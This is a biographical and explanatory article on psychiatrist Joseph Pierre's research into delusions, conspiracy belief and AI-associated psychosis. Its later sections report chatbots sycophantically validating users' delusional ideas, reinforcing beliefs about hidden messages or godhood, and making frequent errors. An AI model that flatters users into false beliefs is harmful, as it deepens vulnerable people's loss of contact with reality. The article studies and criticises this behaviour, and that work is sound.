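# Joseph M. Pierre: psychiatrist, scholar of delusion and false belief, and author of Psych Unseen

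## Training and career at UCLA, the Los Angeles VA and UCSF

Joseph M. Pierre is an American psychiatrist who treats people with psychosis and studies why people hold false beliefs. He is a Health Sciences Clinical Professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where he runs the adult inpatient unit of Langley Porter Psychiatric Hospital. Before that he spent about thirty years in Los Angeles, first as a student and trainee at UCLA, then as a UCLA professor who saw patients at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in West Los Angeles.

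Chatbots came into Pierre's work late. In 2025, reports spread of people losing touch with reality over long conversations with programs such as ChatGPT, and the press came to call this "AI psychosis". Pierre had by then been treating psychosis for a quarter of a century. In *False*, a blog post introducing his book of that name, Pierre (2025) describes a long interest in the "grey area" between mental illness and normality, where religious, ideological and conspiracy beliefs shade into delusions. Many of the chatbot stories seemed to fall in that area, and reporters called him. His UCSF departmental biography, *Joseph Pierre, MD*, lists three press articles about AI delusions from December 16, 2025 to January 26, 2026.

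Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open. His UCSF co-author Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training, explains in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that the popular name implies AI directly causes the psychosis, which may not be true.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can occur in schizophrenia, in severe mood disorders and after taking certain drugs. The main signs are hallucinations, delusions and disorganised thinking. A hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, such as a voice in an empty room. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it, and psychiatrists treat it as a symptom of illness. The DSM-5, the diagnostic manual American psychiatrists use, excludes beliefs that a person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, including articles of religious faith.

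Pierre (2020), in *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief*, illustrates the exclusion with an example. A man who expects the Messiah to come will find plenty of people who agree with him, but a man who believes that God has ordained him as the Messiah will have a much harder time finding any. He is psychotic if he also hears God's voice in an empty room and gives up his job to prepare for his mission.

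### Medical training and the Los Angeles posts

Pierre earned a bachelor's degree in biology and psychology at MIT in 1992 and a medical degree at UCLA in 1996. He completed his residency at the UCLA Neuropsychiatric Institute in June 2000. Doximity, a networking site for doctors, lists his California licence as dating from 1998.

Pierre was publishing as a medical student. The earliest of the 55 publications that UCSF's research directory lists for him, from 1994, is about sertraline, an antidepressant, and akathisia, a restlessness that makes it hard to sit still. The side effects of psychiatric drugs remained one of his subjects for more than twenty years.

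The dates of Pierre's Los Angeles posts are incomplete because several of the biographies that mention them are undated. The earliest biography is probably UCLA's *Joseph M. Pierre, MD*, which lists him as an associate clinical professor and co-chief of the Schizophrenia Treatment Unit at the West Los Angeles VA. In July 2019, an author page also titled *Joseph M. Pierre, MD*, from the psychiatric newsletter publisher Carlat Publishing, lists him as a full clinical professor and chief of the VA hospital's Hospital Psychiatry Division. Since associate clinical professor is the lower rank, he was presumably co-chief before then.

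By June 2020 he had changed jobs again and was acting chief of Mental Health Community Care Systems for the VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System. His paper on delusion-like belief from that month and his August blog post, *Delusion-Like Beliefs* (Pierre, 2020), both give this title. An undated biography on the health information site HealthyWomen, *Joseph Pierre, MD*, omits the word "acting", so he seems to have got the job permanently later. *System Worth Saving* (2017), a site visit report by the American Legion, a veterans' group, ranks the Los Angeles system among the largest that the Department of Veterans Affairs runs.

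Pierre was also associate director of residency education for UCLA and the VA, helping to run the programme he had trained in. The UCLA profile lists this role alongside co-chief of the schizophrenia unit, and *Joe Pierre, MD*, a contributor biography at the online magazine Screenshot, lists it alongside head of hospital psychiatry, so he kept it through at least two clinical posts. According to HealthyWomen, he received a teaching award in 2012 from the UCLA house staff, the hospital's trainee doctors. In 2016 he was first author of a paper on how psychiatry programmes could recruit more residents from groups underrepresented in medicine.

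Pierre's title, "Health Sciences Clinical Professor", is one the University of California gives to faculty who mainly treat patients and teach. He has written or co-written over 100 papers, abstracts and book chapters alongside a clinical job. In *When Are Conspiracy Beliefs Pathological?*, Pierre (2025) describes that job as full-time clinical work focused on people in hospital with psychosis.

### Drug trials, side effects and case reports

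Much of Pierre's early research was on antipsychotics, the drugs that reduce hallucinations and delusions. A newer generation of them had come into wide use in the 1990s, and doctors were still learning about their side effects. Pierre and colleagues at the VA published on new diabetes in patients taking risperidone (2001), sleep apnoea in patients who had gained weight on antipsychotics (2002) and sexual side effects (2002). In 2016 and 2017 he co-authored two randomised trials of behavioural programmes for patients who had become obese on these drugs.

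The paper that best shows Pierre's work as a trialist reports a small trial whose main result was negative. Hallucinations and delusions are called positive symptoms of schizophrenia because they add something to ordinary experience. Negative symptoms are losses, such as a flat face and voice, little speech and a lack of drive. They contribute heavily to patients' disability, and antipsychotics improve them only modestly. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Modafinil for Negative Symptoms in Schizophrenia*, Pierre, Peloian and colleagues (2007) tested whether modafinil, a drug that keeps people with narcolepsy awake, would help. A small study in which everyone knew who was getting the drug had looked promising, but no comparison with placebo had been published.

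The trial enrolled twenty outpatients from the West Los Angeles VA, nineteen of them men, with an average age of about fifty. All stayed on their usual antipsychotic. For eight weeks, ten also took modafinil, most at 200 mg a day, and ten took a placebo. Neither the patients nor the people rating them knew who was taking which. Modafinil did no better than placebo on the main measure, a standard scale of negative symptoms. The average score fell from 38.2 to 36.0 with modafinil and from 38.5 to 36.1 with placebo.

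The groups did differ on one other measure, the clinicians' overall rating of change in each patient. By that rating, seven of the ten patients on modafinil had improved, compared with one of the ten on placebo. Pierre and colleagues suggested that the symptom scale may have missed some of this improvement because it mostly measures changes in what patients do. Their patients were poor and lived in board-and-care homes. Some reported more energy or more interest in company, but may have had no money and nowhere to go. The researchers proposed a further trial combining the drug with a social programme, which would give patients opportunities to act on any increase in motivation.

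The evidence for this attractive idea is thin. The paper compared the groups on fifteen measures, and this was the only one to show a clear difference. With ten patients in each group, the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit on negative symptoms, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The Stanley Medical Research Institute, which funded the trial, reports in its grant record only that modafinil had no effect on symptoms, quality of life or cognition.

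According to HealthyWomen's biography, Pierre won Young Investigator Awards in 2005 from both the International Congress on Schizophrenia Research and the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology. That biography is the only source for the awards, but they are plausible because, according to the modafinil paper, the team presented results at both organisations' meetings that year, in April and December, before the trial had closed. A different prize, a junior faculty research award to Pierre from the West Coast College of Biological Psychiatry and the Janssen Research Foundation, helped to pay for the trial, according to the same paper.

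In 2007, Pierre disclosed research support from Cephalon, which supplied the modafinil, and positions on the speakers' or advisory boards of the drug companies AstraZeneca, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Janssen and Pfizer. Such ties were common among academic psychiatrists at the time. His 2019 and 2020 disclosures list no conflicts.

Biographies from both universities also mention trials of early treatment for young people at high risk of psychosis. These people are in the prodrome, the stage when odd ideas or perceptions have begun but a full psychotic episode has not. The size of Pierre's role is unclear, as none of the 55 titles in the UCSF directory is about such a trial.

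His case reports are more relevant to his later work. A case report describes one patient, or a few, in enough detail for other doctors to recognise similar cases. Pierre wrote or co-wrote reports of psychosis after a course of Bikram yoga (2007), after "bath salts", a family of synthetic stimulants (2011), and after "wax dabs", a highly concentrated form of cannabis (2016). In each case, someone became psychotic after trying something new or newly popular. The doctor then has to work out whether it caused the psychosis, worsened an existing illness, or merely coincided with the start of one, and can rarely tell from one patient. The titles of the yoga and cannabis papers use the cautious words "associated with", which Pierre would use again for chatbots. He also co-wrote a 2025 case report on a patient called "Ms. A".

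He wrote about hearing voices in a similar spirit. A 2010 review dealt with hallucinations in people who have no psychotic disorder, and the title of the 2019 newsletter article on the Carlat page raises the question of whether auditory hallucinations are ever normal. A doctor who immediately prescribes an antipsychotic to a patient who reports hearing voices may be treating an illness the patient doesn't have. Pierre is not a sceptic about psychiatric drugs or mental illness, though. He objects to the old saying that insanity is a sane response to an insane world, at least when people apply it to psychiatric disorders, because it dismisses the contribution of biology. At the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research for clinicians, he has reported on a study suggesting that standard doses of antipsychotics prevent relapse best after a first episode of schizophrenia,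 and on two trials in which the drugs showed no clear advantage over psychotherapy.

Pierre also works as an expert witness in cases involving schizophrenia, the overlap of psychosis with ideological belief, or delusion-like beliefs that are not a sign of illness. An older HealthyWomen biography also lists cases about the side effects of antipsychotics.

### The move to San Francisco

Dated sources suggest that Pierre moved to UCSF in late 2022 or early 2023. The Commonwealth Club's *Why Have False Beliefs and Conspiracy Theories Become so Powerful?* (2022), the listing for his September 1, 2022 talk in San Francisco, still lists him at UCLA. By March 23, 2023, the Finding Genius Podcast (2023) was introducing him as a UCSF professor and unit chief at Langley Porter. Speakers' biographies are often out of date, so he may have changed jobs shortly before the September talk.

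Either way, he arrived before the hospital moved. Langley Porter had opened in 1943 on the Parnassus Heights campus as California's first modern neuropsychiatric institute, and it had 22 beds there when it moved. It reopened at the Mount Zion medical centre on August 19, 2023, with 30 beds, according to UCSF (2023).

The unit he runs is an acute ward, open 24 hours a day all year, for adults with severe psychiatric illness. Staff diagnose and stabilize patients and arrange care elsewhere. According to UCSF's *LPPH Inpatient Program*, the average stay is about eight days, and treatment can include medication, individual and group therapy, family meetings and electroconvulsive therapy. Trainees do the evaluations and much of the treatment under faculty supervision, so the unit chief teaches as well as being the doctor in charge.

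The unit's admission rules limit which patients Pierre meets, which matters for anything he says about chatbots. Patients must be at least eighteen and referred by a mental health clinician. UCSF Health's *Joseph (Joe) Pierre, MD*, describes his patients as adults who need to be in hospital, including people with psychosis and severe mood disorders. Someone who spent a month convinced that a chatbot was conscious, then dropped the idea after talking with a friend, would not be admitted. And with an eight-day stay, the staff see the crisis but have to piece together the months before it from chat logs and the accounts of patients and families.

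So Pierre is well placed to describe what a severe case looks like, but finding out how common such cases are takes a different kind of study. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), in Psychiatric News, reports on one from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI. They examined the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. Such cases were rare overall and most common among people in a first episode of psychosis. First episodes often end in a hospital admission, so a ward like Pierre's probably admits far more than its share of these cases. Even the Vanderbilt study covers only people already in psychiatric care, who are a small and unrepresentative part of all chatbot users.

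## Delusions, conspiracy theories and ordinary false belief

Most people with false beliefs never see a psychiatrist or need to. Pierre counts religious faiths, political ideologies and flattering illusions, such as many people's belief that they are better than average, among normal false beliefs. He argues that because they are normal, psychiatry shouldn't attribute them to mental illness. But he also treats people whose false beliefs are plainly symptoms, and for more than twenty years he has been trying to explain how a doctor can tell the difference.

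Pierre first tried to distinguish religious faith from religious delusion, and later turned to conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of a powerful group. He calls these and similar convictions "delusion-like beliefs". Such a belief is false or unsupported and looks like a delusion at first, but it need not be a sign of illness. Pierre writes that calling a popular conspiracy theory a "mass delusion" is a "pet peeve" of his.

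### Telling a delusion from a delusion-like belief

The usual definition of a delusion, a fixed false belief, can be hard to apply. Nobody can check whether God speaks to a particular patient, and how plausible the idea seems depends on the listener's religion. In *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs*, an interview for psychiatrists, Pierre (2026) adds the example of someone who believes that copies of himself live in other universes, which some physicists think possible. Psychiatrists used to look for "bizarre" content, but they agreed so poorly on what was bizarre that they have largely given up the term. They don't always agree on what is a delusion either. Pierre cites studies in which agreement averaged 0.69 but varied widely, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

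Pierre therefore combines several tests. In *Conspiracy Theory Belief* (2023), he lists four: whether the belief is false, how firmly the person holds it, whether anyone else shares it, and whether it is about that person. Elsewhere he adds a fifth, which is where the belief came from. Delusions often grow out of a strange private experience, such as hearing a voice, while people usually learn conspiracy theories from someone else. Pierre suggests asking, "What makes you believe this?" A believer in a conspiracy theory will probably name a website or a video. One young man, in hospital for methamphetamine use, told him to look at Infowars, the site run by the broadcaster Alex Jones. Pierre found all the patient's theories there and concluded that the man was repeating what he had read.

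The "Pizzagate" case shows how the tests work together. In 2016 Edgar Maddison Welch drove from North Carolina to a pizzeria in Washington, DC, and fired shots there because he had read online that politicians were running a paedophile ring from it. A hypothetical second man believes that the pizzeria's staff have singled him out, follow him home and whisper about him through the walls.

Both men's beliefs are false, but the other tests separate them. Welch learned his belief from the many people who shared it, whereas nobody shares the second man's, which comes from voices only he can hear. Welch seemed completely convinced when he picked up his guns, but he quickly became less certain under questioning. *Believing in conspiracy theories is not delusional*, an article in The Hospitalist by Pierre and the psychiatrist Ronald Pies, quotes Welch's concession that "the intel on this wasn't 100%".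 The second man would be more likely to treat the lack of evidence as proof of how careful his persecutors are. Finally, Welch wanted to save children and didn't think anyone was after him, while the second man, if he acted, would be protecting himself.

Of these tests, self-reference seems to matter most in hard cases. In the 2026 interview, Pierre first says that whether a belief is pathological depends on how the person holds it, including their conviction, preoccupation and emotional investment, and whether they act on it. The interviewer objects that Welch fits this description and, as far as anyone knows, was not psychotic. Pierre answers by turning to self-reference. Welch felt he had to do something about the plot, which Pierre calls "self-relevant consequentiality", but he didn't believe the plot was about him. Self-reference alone doesn't make a belief delusional, though, since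 a woman who says her former husband is following her may be right.

Belief in gang stalking is hard to classify with the tests. People who call themselves "targeted individuals" believe that governments or other powerful groups are watching and harassing them, sometimes with devices that beam voices into the skull. The belief is about the believer, and it often serves to explain voices the person hears. Pierre regards each individual's belief as a textbook paranoid delusion. Yet as many as 1 in 250 people believe in gang stalking, and they have support groups, websites and a common vocabulary. Some also point to "Havana syndrome", an unexplained illness among US embassy staff in Cuba that some American officials blamed on a microwave attack.

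Pierre separates the belief into its parts. The idea that governments spy on people is widely shared and sometimes true. The idea that they have singled out this particular person is more likely to be a delusion, and is the part to check. This is sensible advice, but whether other people share a belief is still a much weaker test of delusion than it once was, because someone with a very odd belief about himself, who used to have trouble finding anyone who agreed, can now find a community in an evening.

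### From mistrust to misinformation

About half the population holds at least one conspiracy belief, so if these beliefs are not symptoms, they need another explanation. Psychologists had mostly looked for traits that set believers apart, such as paranoia or a strong need for certainty, but the results were inconsistent. In *Mistrust and Misinformation* (2020), Pierre proposed an account that starts from people's relationship to authority.

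It begins with what he calls epistemic mistrust, a loss of trust in the sources people normally rely on to learn what is true, such as governments, scientists, doctors and the press. This can range from healthy scepticism to a refusal to believe any official account, and it can be limited to one institution. Sometimes the institution has given people good reason to mistrust it. Pierre's main example is the belief among many African Americans that HIV is man-made, which nearly half of the 500 respondents to one survey held. American government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in the Tuskegee study, so suspicion of medicine had a basis in experience, even though this belief was false. It was also harmful, because people who held such beliefs were less likely to use condoms or keep taking antiviral drugs.

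People who mistrust official explanations look for alternatives. Pierre thinks "conspiracy theorist" is a misleading name for them, because few do any theorising. Most find theories that other people have already written, so he suggests calling them "conspiracy theists". Such theories are plentiful online, and Pierre cites a 2010 count in which 71% of the top Google results for "vaccination" led to anti-vaccination sites.

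Ordinary habits of mind then shape what they accept. People favour claims that fit what they already suspect, and a claim seems truer the more often they see it. Reading conspiracy theories can also deepen the mistrust that started the search, and so lead to more searching.

The model helps explain why factual corrections so often fail. A 1998 paper linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Later studies found no such link, the journal retracted the paper, and its lead author lost his medical licence, but many parents still believe in the link. On Pierre's account, they have heard the correction but don't trust the people making it. Any remedy would have to rebuild trust as well as supply better information.

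Pierre's paper synthesizes other people's research and reports no new data. Most of the studies behind it are surveys, which can show that mistrust and conspiracy belief are correlated but not which came first. The order of the steps is therefore the least well supported part of the model, especially since Pierre cites evidence that conspiracy theories cause mistrust.

### Whether believers also reason badly

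Many people distrust their government without concluding that it created a virus. This suggests that mistrust alone doesn't explain the belief, and that believers must also have a fault in their reasoning. In *Is it pathological to believe conspiracy theories?*, the philosopher Bortolotti (2023) sets out this "two-factor" view. On this view, mistrust explains why the idea of a plot occurs to someone, and the fault in reasoning explains why they don't reject it. They might be unable to reject an implausible idea at the start, or to drop it later as evidence against it mounts.

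Pierre uses scholar Jerome Wakefield's definition of mental disorder, which requires both harm and a dysfunction, meaning that something in the person no longer works as it should. Conspiracy beliefs are sometimes harmful, as when people set fire to phone masts because they think 5G causes COVID-19, but often harmless, as with most people who think the Earth is flat. The harmful ones would count as signs of disorder if they also came from a broken reasoning mechanism.

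Bortolotti replies that ordinary bias is enough to explain belief in conspiracy theories, so there is no need to suppose a deficit. People tend to assume that someone intended a bad event, and that a big event must have had a big cause, so a lone gunman seems too small an explanation for the death of a president. They also resist giving up a theory because they would have to admit they had been wrong. People cling to superstitions and prejudices in much the same way, and nobody diagnoses them for it.

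This is the best reply available, and it fits Pierre's model, whose second component is biased handling of information. But if everyone has these biases, they can't by themselves explain why one mistrustful person becomes a believer and another doesn't. Pierre answers that some people have stronger biases, a greater need for certainty or more exposure to misinformation. That is plausible, but the studies he reviewed had inconsistent findings on which traits matter.

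Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett (2024) raise a different challenge in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions*. Ema Sullivan-Bissett had invited Pierre to a workshop on conspiracy belief at the University of Birmingham. She and Ichino, both philosophers, accept his view that conspiracy beliefs are normal, but they ask why delusions should be any different. They focus on delusions with a single theme, such as Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone they love. These delusions often begin with a very abnormal experience. If ordinary bias can lead someone from mistrust to a conspiracy theory, perhaps it can also lead someone from a strange experience to a delusion, in which case neither belief is pathological.

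Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett exclude the sprawling delusional systems of many people with schizophrenia from their argument, and they allow that something other than the belief, such as the experience behind it, may be pathological. If they are right, a patient who hears voices would still be ill, but a doctor couldn't find the illness by examining the belief alone. Pierre's clinical practice is similar. He notes that psychiatrists often diagnose psychosis from the symptoms that accompany a delusion, and that the hard cases are those where the belief is the only symptom.

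### Why the distinction matters in court

A doctor who is unsure whether a belief is a delusion can wait and see how the patient does, but a court has to reach a verdict. Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* that a defendant with delusions may be exempt from legal responsibility, while one who acted on an extreme belief shared with others is not.

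Pierre and his critics argue over the case of Anders Breivik, the far-right terrorist who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. Norwegian law does not hold a person accountable for a crime committed while psychotic. The first psychiatrists to examine Breivik found him psychotic. After a public outcry, a second team disagreed, and the court held him responsible, reasoning that other right-wing extremists shared his beliefs.

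The psychiatrist Tahir Rahman and colleagues think their field needs a name for such beliefs. They proposed "extreme overvalued belief" for a belief that a person shares with a group, relishes and defends, and holds with growing intensity, sometimes to the point of violence. To test the idea, they asked evaluators to sort twelve written cases into delusions, obsessions and extreme overvalued beliefs, and the evaluators agreed almost perfectly.

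In his 2020 commentary in the *Journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law*, Pierre objected that details in the cases revealed the answers. The people with delusions had other symptoms of psychosis, such as hearing voices, while the people with extreme overvalued beliefs had none. The test included no one with a single delusion and an otherwise normal life, and no delusion shared by two people, so it left out the cases that experts find difficult.

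Pierre also thought the new term fitted Breivik badly. Breivik had called himself commander of the Knights Templar and future regent of Norway, and there was no sign that anyone else believed this. Those claims look like delusions within a shared ideology, and a label that covers only the ideology would leave them out. Pierre suspected that the term was really meant to make insanity defences harder.

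Rahman's side has a practical point, though. An expert who thinks a defendant is not deluded has to tell the jury what the defendant is instead, and the DSM has no term for shared political or religious fanaticism. Kristinsdottir and colleagues report preliminary evidence that forensic psychiatrists can make the distinction when given a clear definition, but the evidence comes from Rahman's own group. Their review of publications from 2005 to 2025 found that researchers still use the competing terms in overlapping ways.

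Pierre would rather have experts describe a belief than label it. In 2019 he had argued in the same journal that they should draw on psychology and misinformation research to tell the court how firmly the defendant holds the belief, how much it preoccupies him and how he came to it. Such testimony can matter even when nobody claims insanity. "Sovereign citizens" deny that US tax law applies to them, usually because of pseudo-legal material they found online. Tax fraud requires a wilful violation, and since the Supreme Court's 1991 ruling in *Cheek v. United States*, a genuine belief that one is obeying the law can count as a defence, though it rarely succeeds as one.

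More broadly, he proposes that courts hold everyone accountable for what they do, deluded or not, and choose sentences to treat, correct and deter, not to exact retribution. This would probably leave little of the insanity defence. The proposal also depends on a view about the purpose of punishment, and research on delusions cannot settle whether that view is right. In the commentary, he also asks whether Welch's lawyer could have argued that Infowars shared the blame for the pizzeria shooting.

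### The argument of *False*

Pierre wrote *False* (Oxford University Press, March 2025) because he couldn't find one good source on why normal people hold so firmly to false beliefs. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab (2025) called the book "intellectually rigorous" in *Machinery of Misbelief*, a review for Psychiatric Times.

The book extends the 2020 model from conspiracy theories to false belief in general, and its subtitle lists the causes as mistrust, disinformation and motivated reasoning. Disinformation is falsehood spread on purpose, whereas misinformation includes honest mistakes. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether one likes the conclusion. For example, a person may accept a welcome study after a quick read but search an unwelcome one for flaws. Pierre cites research suggesting that clever or well-educated people may be especially prone to motivated reasoning because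 they are better at finding such flaws.

Pierre titled the third chapter "Confirmation bias on steroids", a phrase he had already used in his papers for the internet's effect on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and believe whatever supports an existing view. The tendency hasn't changed, but the internet gives people far more material that supports what they already believe. Someone who distrusted vaccines in 1980 might have had to hunt for a sympathetic pamphlet and put up with doubtful friends. Today the same person can search online and find articles, videos and thousands of people who agree, while recommendation software uses each click to offer more of the same.

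Part of this account may be overstated. In 2019 Pierre himself noted studies suggesting that online "echo chambers" and "filter bubbles" shut out opposing views less than people had thought. It is safer to say that the internet makes it easy to find support for almost any belief.

Pierre worries most about how committed a person becomes. In *False*, as Pierre summarises it, a "true believer" is someone whose belief has fused with their identity, and an "activist" feels bound to act on it, which can mean violence. He allows that at this stage it may be fair to speak of individual pathology after all. His advice for everyone else is more modest. In *Why smart people fall for false information*, an interview for UCSF, López González presents it as three steps, starting with recognising that you might be wrong.

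## Psych Unseen and the first writing on chatbots in 2025

For years before *False*, Pierre wrote about false belief for general readers in "Psych Unseen", his column on the Psychology Today website. The column was running by 2016. According to his contributor biography at Screenshot, from his time at UCLA, the column focused on conspiracy theories and the internet. He also wrote an article for Screenshot on why conspiracy theories are so addictive.

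In a 2016 post, Pierre argued that the internet lets anyone find support for a fringe belief. Doctors therefore learn less from whether others share a belief when they judge if it is a delusion. Being alone with an odd idea also gives a person some reason to doubt it, and people who can find others online who share the idea lose that reason.

The support available in 2016 was still limited, because a search engine can only find what somebody has already written. A man who thinks his dentist has hidden a transmitter in his tooth may find other people who believe they have transmitters in their teeth, but he won't find a page about his dentist, which a chatbot can write for him.

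### From search engines to chatbots

Pierre extended the 2016 argument to chatbots on July 2, 2025, in a post titled "Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?" He and his UCSF co-authors later described a chatbot's validation as possibly a new form of "confirmation bias on steroids", his old phrase for the internet's effect on belief. The comparison is a good one, but unlike a search engine, a chatbot composes its answer for one person, from what that person has just typed. It can therefore support a belief that nobody else holds, including a belief about the user. By Pierre's tests, these beliefs are the most likely to be delusions.

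Other researchers have since tried to specify the difference. In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of work on AI-associated delusions, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) identify three features of chatbots that may combine to amplify a delusion: they mirror the user's language, tailor content to that user, and validate ideas without testing them against reality. Older technologies often appeared in delusions, but on this account a chatbot may help to form one. This hypothesis still needs testing.

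The July post also drew on a warning by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who asked in a 2023 *Schizophrenia Bulletin* article whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He was speculating about the software's features and how people use it. The press began reporting actual cases about two years later.

Miles Klee wrote one of the first articles on chatbots and delusion, which Rolling Stone published on May 4, 2025. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) reproduces a passage in which a teacher describes what happened to her partner of seven years. He began by using ChatGPT to organise his day. Within four or five weeks, he was treating it as a trusted companion, listening to it over her and crying as he read its messages aloud. The messages called him a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker".

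In June, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on people whose questions to chatbots had sent them "spiraling". Futurism published *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025) at the end of that month, four days before Pierre's post.

These reports deserved attention, but they are weak evidence about causes. A partner's account can show that someone changed and roughly when, but it is much less likely to show whether he had been sleeping, what drugs he was taking, or whether he had had a milder, unrecognised episode years earlier. A psychiatrist would ask about all of these before deciding what part the chatbot had played.

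### Three terms for three kinds of case

On August 31, 2025, Pierre appeared on the American public television programme PBS News Weekend. In the interview, which Yang and Young published as *What to know about AI psychosis and the effect of AI chatbots*, he said that doctors had mostly seen delusions, not hallucinations. He also used three terms to divide the cases.

AI-exacerbated psychosis is existing psychosis, or a predisposition to it, that chatbot use makes worse. For example, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia might once have believed that his neighbours were spying on him, an idea that medication has kept in the background for years. He then starts describing the neighbours' movements to a chatbot, which helps him chart them. Within a month he is certain again that they are spying on him and has covered his windows with foil.

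AI-induced psychosis is psychosis that chatbot use brings on in someone with no significant psychiatric history. For example, a 41-year-old bookkeeper who has never seen a psychiatrist might notice the same number recurring in her accounts and ask a chatbot what it means. After three weeks of long conversations, she might believe that someone is placing the numbers there as messages to her.

The term "AI-associated psychosis" covers both of these patients, because it means only that psychotic symptoms have appeared alongside chatbot use. It also covers patients whose doctors can't tell what happened. For example, a 20-year-old student might arrive in hospital after a week of almost no sleep, convinced that a chatbot has chosen him to announce that it is conscious. If his flatmates noticed the strange ideas and the constant typing at about the same time, nobody may know which came first.

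Most real cases probably look more like the student's than the other two, at least when the patient first arrives. That is a good reason to prefer the broad term, which a doctor can use on the first day without having to withdraw it later. Calling a case "AI-induced" requires a careful history and perhaps the chat logs.

Pierre told Yang that he thought there was evidence for both exacerbation and induction, but that exacerbation was probably "much more common". He had seen both in his own patients. Some had obvious, long-standing mental illness that worsened while they were using chatbots, and a few had no substantial problems before they came into hospital.

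He also suspects that many of the people in the press reports were less healthy than they seemed. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in their case report on Ms. A, list factors that a journalist could easily miss, such as a mild or undiagnosed mood disorder, a family history of psychosis, recent trauma, lost sleep, and the use of cannabis, prescription stimulants or even caffeine. They also list a belief in the paranormal, a weakness for profound-sounding nonsense, and a willingness to play along with a fantasy.

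The list makes sense as a set of questions for a doctor to ask. It also shows how much the balance between AI-induced and AI-exacerbated cases depends on what counts as a predisposition. The bookkeeper's psychosis is AI-induced if a predisposition means a diagnosable disorder. But if drinking a lot of coffee and enjoying stories about the supernatural also count, hardly anyone is free of predisposition, and AI exacerbated the psychosis in almost every case. Pierre's estimate is plausible under either definition, but researchers would have to settle on one before they could check it.

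Yang also asked how common the problem was among people with no existing mental illness. Pierre said he had to think it was "fairly rare". He reasoned that an enormous number of people use chatbots, while the press had reported only a small number of cases and he had seen only a handful himself, all in hospital.

This was a reasonable guess in August 2025, but the numbers behind it are unreliable. Nobody knew how many cases had gone unreported, and Pierre's ward admitted only severe ones. His patients and the press cases could show that the problem existed but not how often it occurred. The later Vanderbilt study also found such cases rare, but it covered only psychiatric patients.

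### Sycophancy

Pierre's explanation of how a chatbot might strengthen a delusion has three parts, which concern the software, how people use it, and what they take it to be.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and validate what they say. Pierre and colleagues attribute it to design, because companies want their chatbots to be engaging and people enjoy agreement more than contradiction. When the bookkeeper tells her sister about the numbers, the sister may laugh, look worried, or point out that the number is the price of a monthly subscription. Any of these reactions would give the bookkeeper a reason to reconsider. A sycophantic chatbot might instead call the pattern remarkable and offer to look for more examples.

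Pierre made this argument to doctors in *Can AI chatbots validate delusional thinking?* (2025), an opinion piece published in The BMJ on October 23. As UCSF (2026) summarises it, chatbots may encourage delusions by validating what users feel, and they also make frequent errors. These faults are worse together than alone, because an agreeable but accurate chatbot would still get the facts right, and an error-prone one that challenged users would catch some of their mistakes.

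Pierre and his co-authors also think that a chatbot's validation is most likely to damage a person's grip on reality when the conversation turns to metaphysics. In NewsNation's *People risking 'deification' using ChatGPT for emotional support*, Pierre describes users who drift into asking about the meaning of life, or whether they are themselves a god. These questions are riskier because nothing in an ordinary day will correct a wrong answer, whereas someone given the wrong time for a train will discover the mistake at the station.

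Pierre told Yang that OpenAI had tried to make ChatGPT less sycophantic with a version that validated people less, and that there had been a backlash from users who disliked the change. He thinks such validation puts some users at risk. He told NewsNation that adjusting the software could be part of the solution, and that companies should also warn people that these products might contribute to mental illness.

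### Deification

In a second post in July 2025, Pierre used the term "deification" for treating a chatbot as a superhuman or godlike source of truth. This differs from the older habit of treating a computer as a person, which researchers call the "ELIZA effect" after a simple chatbot of the 1960s. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a higher intelligence has a reason to believe it over everyone else, whereas a user who grows attached to it as a friend may still ignore its opinions.

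Pierre objects to treating chatbots as authorities because they are designed to produce plausible replies rather than accurate ones. In the BMJ piece he notes comparisons of chatbots to a Ouija board and to a "psychic's con". People using a Ouija board move the pointer themselves without realising it, then read the message as coming from a spirit. Something similar could happen to the bookkeeper. She suggests that the numbers are messages, and the chatbot, being sycophantic, returns the suggestion in more confident language. Because she deifies the chatbot, she takes its agreement as independent confirmation from something cleverer than she is.

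To support the idea of deification, Pierre and colleagues cite experiments in which users overestimated the accuracy of chatbots' answers, and a finding that people's trust in chatbots depends more on how intelligent the programs seem than on how human they seem. In another study, people who knew less about AI were more eager to use it and more likely to see it as magical. These results suggest that many people put too much faith in chatbots, but none of them is about psychosis. If the attitude is common and psychosis is rare, deification can be at most one of several contributors.

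The concept also risks being circular. A patient who believes that a chatbot is a god may already be delusional, and the belief would then be part of the illness rather than an earlier warning sign. The concept works better in its milder form, the assumption that a chatbot is nearly always right, because researchers could measure that assumption in healthy people and then see who became ill. The letter *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility* criticizes the concept for focusing on the user's attitude when the fault may lie with the product.

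In Pierre's account of conspiracy belief, people lose faith in the usual authorities and go looking for alternatives. Deification is nearly the reverse of this mistrust, because it means placing too much faith in one new authority. The two could easily go together, since a person who no longer believes doctors or newspapers may well ask a chatbot.

### Immersion, and whether heavy use is a cause or a symptom

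The people in these cases had typically used chatbots for hours at a time, often in place of human company, sleep or food. Pierre calls this immersion. He told Yang he thought it was "a kind of dose effect", meaning that the risk rises with the amount of use.

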